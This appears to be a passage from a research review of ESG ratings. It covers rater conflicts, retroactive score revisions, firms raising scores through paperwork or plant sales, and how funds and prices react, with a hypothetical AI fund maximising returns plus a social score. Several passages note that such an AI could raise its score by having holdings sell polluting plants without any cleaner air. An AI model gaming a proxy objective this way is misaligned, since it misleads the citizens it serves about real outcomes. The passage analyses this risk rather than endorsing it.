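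An invented example shows how revising past scores can make them appear to predict returns. In 2015 a rater gives companies A and B a score of 60 each. By 2020 A's shares have doubled and B's have halved. The rater then adopts a new method, applies it to past years, and now lists A at 58 and B at 45 for 2015. A researcher who downloads the data in 2021 will find that the company with the better 2015 score had the higher return. No investor could have profited from this, because the scores were equal in 2015.

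None of this proves that Refinitiv wanted its scores to look profitable. Applying a new method to old years is sensible because it makes the series consistent. Liang notes that the changes were associated with past share returns, but also with company size, sales growth and research spending, and that the direction of the effects varied between parts of the score. Refinitiv also lowered 87% of its scores, which a rater trying to please the companies it covers would be unlikely to do.

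Restated scores can mislead even if the rater had no motive for changing them. Kräussl, Rauh and Stefanova (2025), in *Is ESG a Sideshow?*, built a set of ratings as they stood at each point in time. They warn that researchers using a standard ratings product might falsely infer that higher ratings lead companies to accumulate assets, particularly because scores are restated. An AI manager that learned from today's copy of the data could make the same kind of mistake. It would wrongly conclude that raising S also raises R, so that there is no trade-off between them, and no amount of extra data from the same file could correct the error.

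### Shared owners and shared clients

Some ESG raters now belong to firms that earn fees from the companies being rated, though not for the ESG ratings themselves. Moody's and S&P, which companies pay for credit ratings, have both acquired ESG raters.

Li, Lou and Zhang found in *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* that, after the acquisitions, the ESG raters gave higher ratings to companies that were already paying clients of their new parent companies. The increase was larger for companies that did more business with Moody's or S&P, and smaller for companies that were more transparent about ESG. The smaller increase for transparent companies is consistent with raters using their discretion, because public facts leave less room for generous judgement.

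Ownership seems to have a similar effect. *The Determinants of ESG Ratings* (Tang, Yan and Yao, 2025) found that raters tend to give higher ratings to "sister firms", companies that share a major shareholder with the rater. When a change in the rater's ownership turned a company into a sister firm, its rating from that rater went up afterwards. This second finding helps rule out the possibility that sister firms score higher because large institutions might prefer to own well-run companies, since a new owner buying into the rater gives the company no reason to improve its conduct. The effect was also stronger where the common owner held a larger stake in the rater.

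Both studies follow ratings through a change of ownership, which makes their evidence of bias stronger than a plain comparison of favoured and other companies would. The size of the bias matters as much as its existence. A small bias would hardly show beside the ordinary disagreement between raters, but a maximiser would still pursue it if it were cheaper to obtain than better conduct.

MSCI has a different possible conflict, because it also sells stock market indexes. ETF Stream's *MSCI accused of conflicts of interest in ESG ratings* reports on a paper from Columbia and Emory universities that compared MSCI's ratings with Refinitiv's. MSCI earned 60% of its revenue from indexes, while no significant ESG index relied on Refinitiv's ratings. MSCI's ratings were systematically higher, and the paper argues that raters with large index businesses favour shares with strong returns because an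 ESG index made up of them is easier to sell. This evidence is less convincing than the ownership studies, because the paper compares only two raters, and MSCI sets out to measure financial resilience, so its ratings might well correlate with returns without any conflict of interest.

An AI fund that owned most of an economy would make the ownership problem much worse. If its holdings included the rater, every other company in the portfolio would be the rater's sister firm. Even without owning it, the fund would probably be the rater's largest customer by far.

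### When the method changes

MSCI can also change thousands of grades at once by revising its method. In April 2023 it did this to its fund ratings, which combine the scores of the companies each fund holds. *Enhancements to MSCI's Fund ESG Ratings* (Mahmood, 2023) explains that the old method adjusted the average score to reward funds that held companies with improving grades. By December 2022 about 73% of funds received a positive adjustment, and clients had complained that ratings were drifting upwards. MSCI dropped the adjustment and expected about 31,000 funds to lose their old grade, though Mahmood writes that "the goal posts are shifting, rather than any funds becoming worse".

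MSCI discloses that some of those funds' managers are its clients. A downgrade on that scale is hard to reconcile with the idea that a rater always favors its customers. But the generous grades before 2023 suited the same managers well.

In simulations that MSCI presented in February, the 2026 update changed the letter grades of 37% of issuers. About 26 percentage points came from the new model, and 11 from new data that would have changed grades anyway. Upgrades and downgrades were almost equal, at 18% and 19%. Large companies were less likely to change grade, so only about 24% of the market by value was affected.

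In earlier years, between 25% and 37% of issuers changed grade, so the number of changes in 2026 isn't extreme. The cause is unusual, though, because roughly seven in ten of the changes came from MSCI's decision about how to score, which could change a company's grade even if the company had done nothing. The effect on funds is smaller because gains and losses partly cancel within a portfolio. During its consultation, MSCI estimated that 9.5% of fund ratings could change, none by more than one letter.

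*How Methodological Changes in ESG Ratings Influence Investors* (2025) reports that some investors trade on such changes, and an AI fund that maximises R + wS would have to do the same. Suppose a revision cuts the steelmakers' average score by one point while their furnaces run exactly as before. At w = 0.5, the manager would treat this like a loss of half a percentage point in their average annual return. The fund would sell some of them, and the citizens would pay the trading costs.

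A partial fix is to run the old and new methods side by side and tell the manager to ignore the difference. MSCI made this easier for the 2026 update by giving clients simulated ratings starting in October 2025, about five months before the planned switch. It also planned to send companies the full list of new data points with detailed definitions, which helps honest companies report properly but may also help others prepare cosmetic changes.

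### Would more competition help?

Azarmsa and Shapiro, in *The Market for ESG Ratings* (*Journal of Finance*, 2026), built a theoretical model in which competition between raters can reduce what investors learn, even though competition in many markets punishes sellers of poor products.

Suppose two raters, each with limited effort, can study pollution, labour conditions or both. An investor who buys both ratings is clearly better off if one rater studies only pollution and the other only labour, because their findings add up to a fairly complete picture. If both raters study both subjects, they duplicate part of the work and the total information is less precise.

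If the investor will put money into a company only after good news on both pollution and labour, a rating that covers pollution alone is worth little without the other rater's work on labour. Each rater can make its rating more valuable by covering both subjects, so both may do so, and the investor ends up knowing less. This is most likely when investors care strongly about ESG, so more demand may not produce better ratings.

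In the model, greenwashing directly makes ratings less informative because company reports are false. It also makes investors more suspicious, so they want good news on several subjects before they buy, and this pushes raters further towards covering everything.

The model also supports a more favourable view of disagreement between raters than critics hold. In the model, raters who specialise disagree the most, because they measure different things, but they also give investors the most information. Azarmsa and Shapiro connect this with the 38% of divergence that *Aggregate Confusion* attributed to scope. They don't claim that all disagreement is good, and their argument is no reason to worry less about the 56% that came from measurement. The result is theoretical, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

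A very large buyer such as the AI fund could avoid the trap by hiring one rater for pollution and another for labour, and committing to buy both ratings. Neither rater would then need to produce a rating that sells on its own. The fund would lose the second opinion on each subject, which might be worth paying for separately.

### What regulators require

The EU's Regulation 2024/3005 has applied to ESG raters since July 2026. Raters established in the EU need authorisation from ESMA, the EU's financial markets supervisor. They must disclose their methods, models and main assumptions. They must also manage conflicts of interest, including by following limits on selling services such as consulting alongside ratings. MSCI's *Procedures of engagement with rated items* states that its ratings business gives no advice on how to improve an individual rating.

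Britain is moving more slowly. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms, opened a consultation in December 2025 on rules for transparency, governance, conflicts of interest and complaint handling. The rules are due to take effect in June 2028. Japan chose a code of conduct instead, and ERM notes that its regulator has reported significant improvements in raters' transparency and internal processes.

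These rules deal with accuracy only indirectly. The EU requires raters to use a rigorous method and be able to justify it, but it lets them choose the method and doesn't define a correct score. Doing more would be difficult, because ESG has no event that would prove a rating wrong, as a default does for a credit rating. Azarmsa and Shapiro support transparency, but warn that forcing raters towards common methods could make their scores more correlated while leaving investors with less information.

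Disclosing the method wouldn't have exposed everything described here. The traffic light study is about the gap between the written rules and the published scores, which an outsider can measure only with the scores from before the committee met. Researchers discovered Refinitiv's rewriting because they had kept an old download. A public fund's contract could require the rater to provide its unadjusted scores and a dated copy of every release, which the rater may not later replace.

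## Do firms raise their scores without changing what they do?

Companies can raise their ESG scores in several ways that change little or nothing for workers, neighbours or the climate:

- Write a policy, or set up a committee, that the rater gives points for.
- Publish information that the company used to keep to itself. If the rater is lenient about gaps, keep quiet about the bad parts.
- Fill in the rater's questionnaire, or argue with its draft report.
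- Sell the plants that pollute most.
- Describe the same conduct in more flattering words.
- Wait for the rater to change its method or add weaker companies to the comparison.

Few of these methods involve lying, and some are worth doing anyway. A sustainability report can help its readers even if the company publishes it only to raise its score. To tell a cosmetic change from a real one, researchers have to measure conduct as well as scores, and conduct is much harder to measure.

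### Writing a policy once it counts

If companies manage their ratings, they should improve fastest on whatever the rater has just made more important. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2024), in *ESG Ratings Management*, tested this with data from Sustainalytics. (Jess Cornaggia is also one of the researchers behind the study of MSCI's committees.)

Until late 2019, Sustainalytics scored each company from 0 to 100 on about 60 criteria, such as employee turnover or the existence of a human rights policy. The company's rating was the sum of these scores, each multiplied by a weight, typically 1% or 2%. Sustainalytics often changed the weights, so researchers could check what happened to a company's score on a criterion when that criterion began to count for more.

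The study covered 300 companies that Sustainalytics had rated every month from August 2009 to September 2019, excluding banks, insurers and utilities. It compared a company's score on each criterion with the company's usual score on that criterion, its scores on other criteria that month, and other companies' scores on the same criterion. These comparisons rule out many other explanations. For example, if all companies were appointing more diverse boards, the comparison with other companies would cancel out that trend.

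Each percentage point that Sustainalytics added to a criterion's weight was associated with a 0.9-point rise in a company's score on that criterion in the same month. That rise is about 14% of the standard deviation of monthly score changes, which is 6.56 points. Scores didn't fall when Sustainalytics lowered a weight.

An average rise of 0.9 points out of 100 is small, but it could come from large jumps at a few companies. Sustainalytics used only 17 different values for these scores, most often 0 and 100, because many criteria are yes-or-no questions. The average would rise by about one point if one company in a hundred jumped from 0 to 100 and the rest did not change. With a weight of 2%, that jump would add 2 points to the company's overall rating.

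The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error is 0.43, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 1.7. For governance criteria alone, the effect isn't statistically significant.

The gain may also not last. The researchers' model includes the criterion's weight one month earlier and one month later, with estimates of −0.38 and −0.44, neither of which is significant. But once a weight has been higher for a few months, both of these estimates apply along with the same-month estimate, and the three add up to 0.08 points. The results are therefore better evidence of a jump in the month of the change than of a permanent rise.

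### Why did scores jump so quickly?

To test whether companies had really improved, the researchers used two records that don't come from Sustainalytics. RepRisk, a data firm, collects news about companies' ESG scandals, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes figures on the toxic chemicals that industrial plants release. The researchers split each score into a part that the weights predict and a remainder. Companies with a larger predicted part had no fewer scandals over the next year, even when the researchers counted severe or widely reported ones more heavily.

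They found almost nothing on toxic chemicals either. They ran 21 tests of the weight-driven part for criteria that measure environmental performance. The two significant results they highlight are that, two years later, companies sent slightly smaller amounts of chemicals off site for treatment and transferred slightly less in total. The larger drop was about 0.005 standard deviations, and with 21 tests, one or two such results can easily occur by chance.

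This evidence is weaker than it looks. The weight-driven part of the score is just the weight converted to another scale, so the researchers were testing whether companies have fewer scandals when one of about 60 criteria is given more weight. Even a real improvement on one criterion, such as renewable energy use, might not prevent any scandals.

The remainder of the score didn't predict fewer scandals either. Companies with a higher remainder had slightly more scandals that spanned several ESG areas. If the remainder predicts conduct no better than the suspicious points do, the test can't show that the suspicious points are fake. It may only show that one rater's scores are a poor guide to future trouble. Cornaggia and Cornaggia cite Serafeim and Yoon (2022), who found that the consensus of several raters predicted ESG news, while individual raters' scores didn't always do so.

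Sustainalytics may also have changed how it scored a criterion when it changed the criterion's weight. If so, some scores should have gone up and others down. Scores did move more than usual when weights rose, but mostly upwards. This counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a rater can also change its method to score more generously.

The data don't fit another explanation the researchers considered, that Sustainalytics was trying to please companies by dropping criteria on which they did badly. The dropped criteria had an average score of 61.5 in their final month, compared with 47.6 for new criteria in their first month, and scores on the dropped criteria hadn't been falling beforehand.

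Cornaggia and Cornaggia prefer the explanation that companies persuaded Sustainalytics to raise their scores. Before publishing a rating, Sustainalytics sent the company a draft report and asked for feedback. Its head of ESG research wrote that some people inside companies "forcefully argue for their point of view". A company that learned that money laundering now counted for more in its rating could write a short policy on it in an afternoon and send it in.

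Some details fit this account well. The jump was largest for criteria about policies and other preparations, which are the easiest to change quickly. It was also larger among companies with more sales in Europe, where customers tend to care more about ESG. The same was true of companies with more ESG funds as shareholders, though the evidence for this is weaker.

There is decent evidence that scores rise with weights, although the effect is small. Companies probably caused the rise with quick paperwork and persuasion, but the researchers had no record of what companies sent to Sustainalytics. The claim that companies didn't change what they do is the least certain, because the test behind it would have missed many real changes.

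### When silence stopped paying

Refinitiv lowered most of its past scores in 2020, probably because it had changed how it treated missing answers. Many of its questions are yes-or-no, such as whether a company has a water efficiency policy. Kiesel and Schnitzler (2024), in *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?*, explain that a yes used to be worth 1, a no 0 and a blank 0.5. A company without a water policy therefore scored higher by leaving the question blank than by answering no. Since April 2020, a blank has also been worth 0.

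Kiesel and Schnitzler downloaded scores for the same companies and years twice, in February and September 2020. The average company had lost 7.8 points out of 100, and some had lost as many as 25. They then used data for 6,149 companies from 2018 to 2023 to see how the companies responded.

Companies that lost more points later regained more, about 2.6 points relative to other companies for every 10 lost. Among those that lost more than 10 points, the share with a sustainability report rose from 40% to more than 80% within two years of the change. The share with a sustainability committee rose from under 40% to 60% by 2022.

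A company's score was almost 10 points higher on average after it introduced a sustainability report, and about 7 points higher after it set up a committee. Introducing a report could therefore more than offset the average company's loss. However, the number of companies joining the UN Global Compact did not rise comparably.

The same companies also gained at S&P Global, by about 1.2 points for every 10 they had lost at Refinitiv. S&P Global sends companies a questionnaire, and a company's score there rose by almost 10 points after it responded. Refinitiv can't see the answers, and responding made no significant difference to how far companies recovered in its ratings. If companies that filled in the questionnaire had also been improving their conduct, Refinitiv would probably have detected some of the improvement.

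The companies might have done all this without the new rule. Those that later lost most were already improving in 2019, before the rule, and the improvement didn't speed up in 2020. Kiesel and Schnitzler therefore don't claim that the rule caused it. The S&P Global scores show no such early trend, which is some evidence that the rule had an effect. But companies had also begun to publish more sustainability reports before the rule.

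Carbon emissions did not follow the same pattern as the paperwork. The companies that had lost points didn't cut their emissions more than others did. The companies that had gained from the new rule did cut their carbon intensity (emissions per unit of revenue) and the indirect emissions of their supply chains, but total emissions from their own operations did not change significantly. Their carbon intensity had started higher, and in 2022 their average was still above the other companies' starting level in 2018.

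A company's carbon intensity can also fall without any change in what it does. An oil company's emissions per dollar of revenue, for instance, go down when the oil price goes up, even if it burns as much fuel as before.

Kiesel and Schnitzler also acknowledge that companies new to reporting may need more time to cut emissions. A new committee is unlikely to get equipment such as a furnace replaced in its first two years, so data ending in 2023 can't show whether the paperwork was a substitute for action or a first step towards it. The interview studies they cite suggest it was a substitute. In a 2021 study, 18 Italian companies mainly improved their disclosure, and in a 2022 study covering 60 companies, many responses to ratings were symbolic. Interviews can reveal motives that rating data can't, but such small samples may not be representative.

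The study is strong evidence that paperwork raises scores, because Refinitiv counts reports and committees directly. Its evidence that the new rule caused the paperwork is weak, and it can't show whether the paperwork will eventually lead to cleaner production.

An investor can separate what firms promise from what they achieve by scoring the two separately. *Tilting the Wrong Firms* (2026) does this with over 150 metrics for 9,130 companies in 77 countries. One score covers reports, policies and targets, and the other covers outcomes and controversies. Setting up a new committee would raise the first score but not the second.

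### Doing nothing at all

Some companies get a higher score without even writing a policy. Cornaggia and Cornaggia report that *Bloomberg Businessweek* reviewed 155 upgrades by MSCI and concluded that as many as half of the companies had only benefited from changes in the rating method.

A company can also move up in the ratings because the rater starts covering weaker companies. Refinitiv extended its US coverage from the Russell 1000 share index to the broader Russell 3000. The added companies scored lower, so some of the original ones rose by comparison. Kiesel and Schnitzler cite a 2024 study by Choi and colleagues, who found that ESG funds then became more likely to buy shares in the companies that had risen this way.

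This is the clearest example of scores rising without better conduct, because the companies did nothing to cause the increase. For the same reason, it isn't gaming. But an AI manager that sees only the score would treat the increase as progress.

### Selling the pollution

A company can also cut its recorded pollution by selling the plant that produces it. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing?*, examined 888 sales of polluting industrial plants between 2000 and 2020. They took pollution figures from the EPA's Toxic Release Inventory, to which plants in certain industries must report their releases of hundreds of chemicals. These self-reported figures could contain errors or even fraud, but they don't depend on a rater's opinion.

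A plant might pollute less after a sale for reasons unrelated to the sale, such as new regulations or a weak economy. The researchers therefore compared sold plants with plants that kept their owners:

effect of the sale = change at sold plants − change at similar unsold plants

Suppose a plant's solvent releases per year fall from 100 tonnes before its sale to 90 tonnes afterwards. If releases from similar unsold plants also fall from 100 to 90, the effect of the sale is −10 − (−10) = 0. If they fall only to 97, the effect is −10 − (−3) = −7 tonnes, and the new owner may deserve some credit.

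An earlier draft, Duchin, Gao and Xu (2022), describes the comparison in more detail. The researchers tracked each chemical at each plant separately, because a tonne of one can do far more harm than a tonne of another. In one version, they matched sold plants with never-sold plants in the same industry and state. They looked at total releases and releases relative to production, and repeated the analysis with the chemicals weighted by toxicity. Sold plants did not become significantly cleaner than unsold ones in any of these versions, and the new owners did not do more to reduce or treat the waste.

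The measured effect of a sale could be zero even if both sold and unsold plants had become cleaner. This might happen if owners sold the plants that only somebody else could clean up and kept those they could clean up themselves. But when the researchers looked at the two groups separately, pollution hadn't meaningfully fallen in either. They also checked whether buyers or sellers had cut pollution at their other plants, and found that the combined total didn't fall.

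The buyers tended to be companies that attract less attention. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely than sellers to be privately held and 4.7 points less likely to have an ESG rating. They were also 5.4 points more likely to be based in a Republican county, which the researchers use as a sign of weaker political pressure over the environment. With differences of only about 5 points, many of the plants still went to public companies with ESG ratings.

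Many sellers kept ties to the plants they sold. Buyers often already had supply or joint-venture relationships with the sellers, or formed new ones after the sale, so a seller could keep using what the plant made. After a sale, sellers were also considerably more likely than at other times to emphasise improvements in their environmental policies on calls with investors.

### What the seller gained

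Duchin and colleagues report that a sale raised the seller's environmental rating by 160% on average and its overall ESG rating by 103%. These percentages are probably so large because the average starting rating is close to zero. For KLD, one of the raters in the study, the researchers subtracted the number of weaknesses listed for a company from the number of strengths. In the 2022 draft, the average company had 0.15 more environmental strengths than weaknesses. If the average in the final paper is similar, a 160% rise is about 0.24, or roughly a quarter of one strength.

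The draft expressed the gain as 27% of a standard deviation for the environmental rating and 22% for the overall one, a noticeable but modest improvement.

The seller's chance of facing an EPA enforcement action also dropped by about 5 percentage points, compared with an average of 7%. The raters were therefore not necessarily fooled. A company with fewer polluting plants is less exposed to fines and clean-up costs, so a rater that measures financial risk is right to raise the company's rating, even though the air is no cleaner.

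Xu said in *The Pollution Shell Game* (Moist, 2025) that the sales are "perfectly legal", and that most rating schemes focus on what is within a company's legal boundary and pay much less attention to its supply chain. In the 2022 draft, the researchers suggested that raters also count pollution at suppliers and partners. This would catch a seller that keeps buying from its old plant, but not one that no longer does business with it.

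The evidence on pollution is among the strongest in this field, because it comes from comparing physical releases at sold and unsold plants and checking several ways a real improvement could have stayed hidden. But companies choose which plants to sell, so the comparison isn't an experiment. And even with an average effect of zero, a particular buyer may well have cleaned up a particular plant.

The evidence that the sales caused the higher ratings is also good, though less complete. In the draft, sellers' ratings rose after sales of polluting plants but not after sales of other assets, so the rise can't be a general effect of selling assets. But a company under pressure may sell a plant and launch a new environmental programme in the same year, and both could raise its rating.

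For the AI fund, a plant sale could be an easy way to raise S, the social score in its objective. Suppose S is an average over the rated companies in its portfolio, and one of them sells its dirtiest steelworks to a private company that no rater covers. S goes up, even though the citizens' air is no cleaner. If the fund also owns the buyer, it keeps the steelworks' profits too.

### Flattering words

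A company can call itself sustainable at almost no cost, whereas selling a plant takes lawyers and a buyer. Economists call such statements cheap talk. If investors pay more for companies that call themselves sustainable but can't check the claim, both clean and dirty companies will make it. Investors will then learn nothing from the claim and should eventually stop paying for it.

*Demystifying Cheap Sustainability* (2026) examines whether companies can still communicate credibly when they can greenwash so easily. It cites Jiang and colleagues (2025), who found that the market barely reacted when companies missed their carbon-reduction targets. If investors neither check companies' claims nor punish companies that fail to live up to them, even well-meaning companies have little reason to word their claims carefully.

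*Strategic Environmental Deception* (2026) points out that managers can also choose language that obscures bad environmental news, because environmental disclosure is less standardised than financial reporting and often leaves the presentation to them. Such language may well raise a company's ESG rating, since raters read company reports, but there is much more direct evidence that policies and committees raise ratings.

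### Do large companies greenwash more, or do people watch them more?

Researchers can also study misleading claims by counting complaints about them. Kathan and colleagues collected 417 accusations of greenwashing against large European firms. We can't tell from accusations alone which firms mislead most, because a misleading claim leads to an accusation only if someone notices it.

The expected number of accusations is roughly the number of misleading claims multiplied by the chance that somebody checks each one. Suppose a large company makes 200 environmental claims a year, a small one makes 20, and a tenth of each company's claims are misleading. That gives 20 misleading claims for the large company and 2 for the small one. If journalists and campaigners check half of the large company's claims but only a tenth of the small company's, the large company can expect 20 × 0.5 = 10 accusations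 and the small one 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. Judged by accusations, the large company looks fifty times worse, although the same share of each company's claims is misleading.

Good ratings can have the same effect as size. A highly rated company has probably published more policies and targets, which gives critics more to check, and exposing it makes a better story than exposing a company nobody admired. It may also have earned its rating partly through misleading claims. A researcher could separate these explanations by randomly sampling equal numbers of claims from large and small companies, and from well-rated and poorly rated ones, and checking them all equally carefully.

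Size can also make greenwashing easier to hide. Duchin and colleagues found that companies with complex structures and dispersed ownership were more likely to respond to environmental pressure by selling polluting plants. They read this as a sign that companies greenwash more when they are harder for outsiders to monitor. If large companies are accused of greenwashing more often, greater scrutiny probably explains a good part of the difference, but we can't tell how much from the accusations alone.

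### Why measures of greenwashing disagree

A researcher who doesn't want to rely on accusations can try to calculate greenwashing as the gap between what a company says and what it does:

greenwashing = talk − walk

Talk could be measured by how much a company discloses, or by how positively its executives discuss the environment with investors. If walk is measured by an ESG rating, the greenwashing score, which is talk minus walk, depends on the choice of rater because raters disagree. Suppose two raters assess the same conduct by a company whose talk is 1 unit above average. Rater A puts its walk at 1.2 above average, which gives a greenwashing score of −0.2 and makes the company look modest. Rater B puts its walk at 0.5 below average, which gives a score of 1.5 and makes it look like a serious greenwasher.

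The subtraction doesn't necessarily reduce the disagreement. Suppose that all the scores have the same spread and that two measures of greenwashing use the same talk score but different raters. If r is the correlation between the raters, and c is the correlation between talk and either rating, then:

correlation between the two greenwashing measures = (1 − 2c + r) / (2 − 2c)

Berg and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.53 between raters' environmental scores. If the correlation between firms' talk scores and each rater's scores is 0.5, greenwashing measures based on different raters also have a correlation of 0.53, so they agree no better than the ratings did. If talk is uncorrelated with the ratings, the correlation between the measures rises to about 0.77, but only because both contain the same talk score.

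Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki (2026) found that different measures of greenwashing produced different results for the same 200 firms. A ranking of the worst greenwashers may therefore depend as much on the measure used as on the companies.

Replacing the rating with a count of environmental incidents removes the raters from the calculation. But an incident is counted only if somebody notices and reports it, so companies that attract more attention will again tend to look worse.

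### Companies that did improve

Some companies respond to a bad rating by behaving better. Chatterji and Toffel (2010) were among the first to study how companies respond to their first ESG rating. Kiesel and Schnitzler report that they found companies with poor initial ratings improved their ESG performance more than companies with good ones.

The finding doesn't prove that the ratings caused the improvement, because bad years tend to be followed by more normal ones. Suppose two factories each release 10 tonnes of a chemical in an average year. In the year before they are first rated, one releases 15 tonnes and gets a poor rating, while the other releases 5 and gets a good one. A year later both are back at 10 tonnes, and the poorly rated factory appears to have cut its releases by a third.

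A comparison with unrated companies that had equally bad years would help rule this out. Poorly rated companies may also have more cheap improvements left to make, which would be real but might have happened without a rating. The result is therefore suggestive evidence that ratings can change conduct. Whether investors' money drives such a change is a separate question.

Environmental pressure also led to some action besides selling plants. Duchin and colleagues combined several sources of pressure, including coverage by ESG raters, pension fund ownership and local politics, into a single index. Relative to their usual levels, a one-standard-deviation increase in the index raised the likelihood of selling a plant by 54%, and the likelihood of closing a plant or trying to reduce pollution by between 9% and 31%. These increases are from different starting points, so sales didn't necessarily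 outnumber clean-ups.

Cost may explain much of the pattern. A company that can earn the same points with a new policy or a new furnace will usually write the policy first. In Refinitiv's data, the companies that cut their carbon intensity were mostly those that already had sustainability reports and committees, so they had fewer points left to gain that way. This may mean that companies turn to real cuts once the easier points run out, but these companies were also heavier emitters to begin with and may have faced pressure to cut emissions regardless of Refinitiv's ratings.

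## Does tying money to a social score change what firms do?

Investors can reward a company's ESG score by buying its shares, and a contract can tie a bonus or an interest rate to the score. Both reward the score in the hope of improving the company's conduct.

An investor who buys shares on the stock market pays the previous owner, not the company. The purchase helps the company only if it raises the share price, because the company can then sell new shares for more. Suppose a company is expected to earn $8 a year per share. If investors pay $100 for a share, their expected return is 8%, which is the company's cost of capital. If green investors bid the price up to $107, the cost of capital falls to about 7.5%, and some projects that weren't worth doing at 8% become worthwhile.

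*The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (2023) describes two ways that tying money to ESG ratings could do some good. Through a "growth channel", highly rated companies get cheaper capital, invest more and grow faster, while the others invest less and grow more slowly. Through a "reform channel", companies improve their practices to get the higher share price that comes with a better rating. Both channels require funds to invest according to the ratings, that investment to move share prices, and companies to respond to those prices.

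### Do funds follow the grades?

ESG funds seem to follow MSCI's ratings. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel (2024) compared five major ratings and found that only MSCI's could explain what US funds with an ESG mandate held. An earlier draft of the paper, from 2023, covers 3,665 listed US companies, whose grades MSCI changed 4,679 times between 2013 and 2020. Two years after a downgrade, ESG funds owned 13.1% less of the company than they had a month before it, and two years after an upgrade they owned 17.1% more.

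These funds took up to two years to sell after a downgrade. The researchers think managers mostly used the grades to comply with their funds' mandates, since a manager who read a downgrade as bad news about the business would presumably have sold at once.

The amounts were tiny. In September 2020 the funds together held $71 billion and owned about 0.03% of the average company. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a $3 million holding, and cutting it by 13.1% means selling about $400,000 of shares.

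Funds also buy when a grade rises for no good reason. Refinitiv's expansion of its US coverage, which lifted the scores of companies that had done nothing, gave researchers a way to test this. Choi, Ferri and Macciocchi (2023), in *Do Investors Fixate on ESG Ratings?*, explain that Refinitiv scores a company by its rank among its peers:

score = (peers that do worse + ½ × companies with the same value) / all companies with a value

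A company that beats 40 others in an industry of 100 and ties with none scores 40.5 / 100, or about 0.41, because the formula adds half a point for each company with the same value, including the company itself. If Refinitiv adds 100 smaller companies and 80 of them do worse, the score rises to 120.5 / 200, or about 0.60. The company then qualifies for an index that admits only companies above 0.5.

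On average, the companies that Refinitiv already covered gained 19.3 points out of 100, while Sustainalytics' scores for the same companies fell slightly. The researchers compared 547 companies whose scores had risen with 432 newly added ones, and 101 ESG funds with 6,852 ordinary funds. Relative to ordinary funds, ESG funds became about 1 percentage point more likely to hold a company whose score had risen. For funds that track an index, the difference was 3.4 points. Funds that already held a company didn't buy more of it, probably because many of them weight their holdings by market value.

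In the draft, index funds account for most of the effect. The published version, *Do Mutual Funds Respond to Mechanical Changes in ESG Ratings?*, also finds the effect in actively managed ESG funds, whose managers are supposed to do their own research. It is stronger in active funds that manage less money, hold more companies or charge lower fees.

The comparison is weakened by the fact that the companies that gained were larger than the new ones, and ESG funds may have been moving towards large companies in 2016 anyway. Comparing ESG funds with ordinary funds removes trends that affected all funds, but not a trend among ESG funds alone.

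Esade's *ESG ratings shape markets* reports almost the opposite pattern after MSCI changed its method in 2010. Companies whose scores rose because of the change gained 16.9% more individual shareholders, while institutions hardly reacted. The two results are compatible because the Esade study counted all institutions, and funds that must hold highly rated companies would have been a small minority of them.

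Fund managers also chase higher sustainability ratings for their own funds. *Fund Competition under Conflicting ESG Rating Methodologies* (Rudkin, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Gantchev and colleagues, who found that managers changed their holdings to improve their Morningstar sustainability ratings and that the changes hurt financial performance. In this report's terms, the managers gave up some R for a higher S.

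Rudkin's paper is a theoretical model of what happens when raters disagree. A fund can make changes that raise its scores from both of two raters, or changes that raise one score and lower the other. The more the raters disagree, the less a fund gains from the first kind of change, so each fund favours the rater its clients prefer. In the basic version of the model, the funds end up with lower scores from both raters.

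### What does a downgrade cost a company?

According to Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, a company's shares returned 2.37% less than expected in the year after an ESG downgrade. Upgrades had a weaker positive effect. In the paper's 2023 draft, the shortfall peaks at 3.78% after 19 months.

For the $10 billion company, a 2.37% loss is $237 million, roughly 600 times the value of the shares that ESG funds sold. Those sales can't plausibly explain it. Many other investors may watch MSCI's grades without calling themselves ESG funds. Or the downgrades may have come with real trouble at the company, which a rating of financial risk is meant to detect. The slow fall in price fits the researchers' view that investors' preferences were responsible, but it doesn't rule out trouble that emerged slowly.

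Other estimates vary a lot. The study of MSCI's committees put the loss after a downgrade at 2.8% over a year, but it shares an author and a rater with this one, so it is hardly independent. *ESG ratings in motion*, by Vasenin, Shanaev and colleagues, found abnormal returns of about 1% a month after MSCI's rating changes between 2017 and 2021, which is several times larger. However, the asset manager Mirova describes a replication of a 2022 study that had reported a loss of 1.2% a month after downgrades. After the replicators corrected errors in the method, the loss was no longer distinguishable from zero, and a second rater's data gave the same result. There is probably some penalty for a downgrade, but its exact size is too uncertain to rely on.

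Companies barely responded to changes in their ESG ratings. Their capital expenditure (spending on plant and equipment) didn't change noticeably in the two years after an upgrade or downgrade, and neither did MSCI's scores for how they managed environmental and social issues. Only their governance changed, improving after a downgrade and weakening after an upgrade.

A return to average after an unusual year, as with the two factories in the last section, could explain part of the governance result, though environmental and social scores should then have returned to average too, and they didn't. The researchers' explanation, which they call speculative, is that governance reforms are cheaper and less controversial.

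Total capital expenditure is a crude measure of reform, because a clean furnace may cost a company about as much as a dirty one. The 2023 draft also cites a more hopeful 2022 study by Gantchev, Giannetti and Li, which found that companies in an international sample improved their environmental and social practices after bad press, with large effects on environmental practices. A newspaper story about a particular spill may put more pressure on a company than a lower letter grade does.

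### A small cut at a dirty company

The evidence so far is about the average company, but companies differ enormously in how much they could change. Hartzmark and Shue (2024), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, compare two S&P 500 companies. Travelers, an insurer, emitted 33,477 tonnes of carbon in 2021, while Martin Marietta, which makes building materials, emitted about 5.1 million. Eliminating all of Travelers' emissions would save less carbon than a 1% cut at Martin Marietta.

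Comparing percentage cuts hides how many tonnes each firm saves. Suppose a clean firm emits 5 tonnes per million dollars of sales, and a dirty firm of the same size emits 200 times as much, or 1,000 tonnes. A 10% cut by the clean firm saves 0.5 tonnes per million dollars, while a 1% cut by the dirty firm saves 10 tonnes, twenty times as much. A rater that compares percentages would score the clean firm's effort ten times higher.

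Hartzmark and Shue sorted US companies into fifths by emissions per dollar of revenue, and the average company in the dirtiest fifth emitted 261 times as much as the average one in the cleanest. In research on the *carbon burden* of US companies, published by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, the 30 largest emitters account for all the decarbonisation predicted for US corporations by 2050.

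What matters, then, is how the dirty companies react to dearer capital. Hartzmark and Shue call this the impact elasticity:

impact elasticity = change in environmental impact / change in cost of capital

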